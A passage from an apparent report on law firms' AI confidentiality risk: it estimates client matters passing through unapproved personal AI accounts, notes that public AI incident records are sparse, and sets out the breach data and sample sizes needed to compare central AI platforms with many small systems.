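Even so, rejecting a central platform doesn't guarantee that client data stays in the document system. At a firm with 1,000 fee earners, Access Legal's figure would mean 590 people using unapproved tools. If each put client information from five matters a year into a personal account, 2,950 matters a year would pass through accounts the firm can't monitor or clear. That is almost as many matters as were exposed through the fifty small systems in the invented example. Sending a file to an AI provider is less serious than losing it to a thief,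 but it may itself be a breach of confidentiality under the strict English duty.

The survey doesn't show how much an approved platform would reduce this. Half of the fee earners wanted AI built into their case management system, but only a quarter of firms offered it, which suggests that some would switch if their firm did. A firm could find out by measuring traffic to public AI sites before and after it introduces its own tool. Disciplinary reports would be a poor guide, since the SRA received only 42 reports of potential AI misuse of any kind in a year.

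### Incident data that could answer the question

Public records of AI incidents are too sparse to compare the risk of one central platform with that of many separate ones. The AI Incident Database's entry on Lilli, *Incident 1412*, is based on a single report, CodeWall's own post. Incident lists also leave out systems that had no breach, so nobody can use them to calculate a breach rate.

Insurers or regulators would first need to count how many AI systems each firm runs and how many matters each system holds. For every breach, they would then need to record

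- how the intruder got in, and whether through the AI platform, an employee's account or a supplier
- how many matters the intruder could reach, how many they opened and how many they copied
- how long the firm took to notice
- whether anyone changed a system prompt or a permission

Griffin (2026), in *KPMG Canada says client documents compromised in cybersecurity breach*, reports that an outsider gained access to certain tax documents. The breach would be important evidence about central AI platforms if the documents came from a shared search index, but would reveal very little about them if the documents came from an employee's mailbox.

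To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a 1 per cent and a 3 per cent annual breach rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 770 system-years of data on central platforms and another 770 on small systems. A system-year is one system running for one year. About 200 firms with central platforms could supply the first half in four years. Sixteen firms with fifty small systems each could supply the other half in one year, but systems within one firm tend to share staff and logins, so researchers would need more firms than that for a reliable answer.
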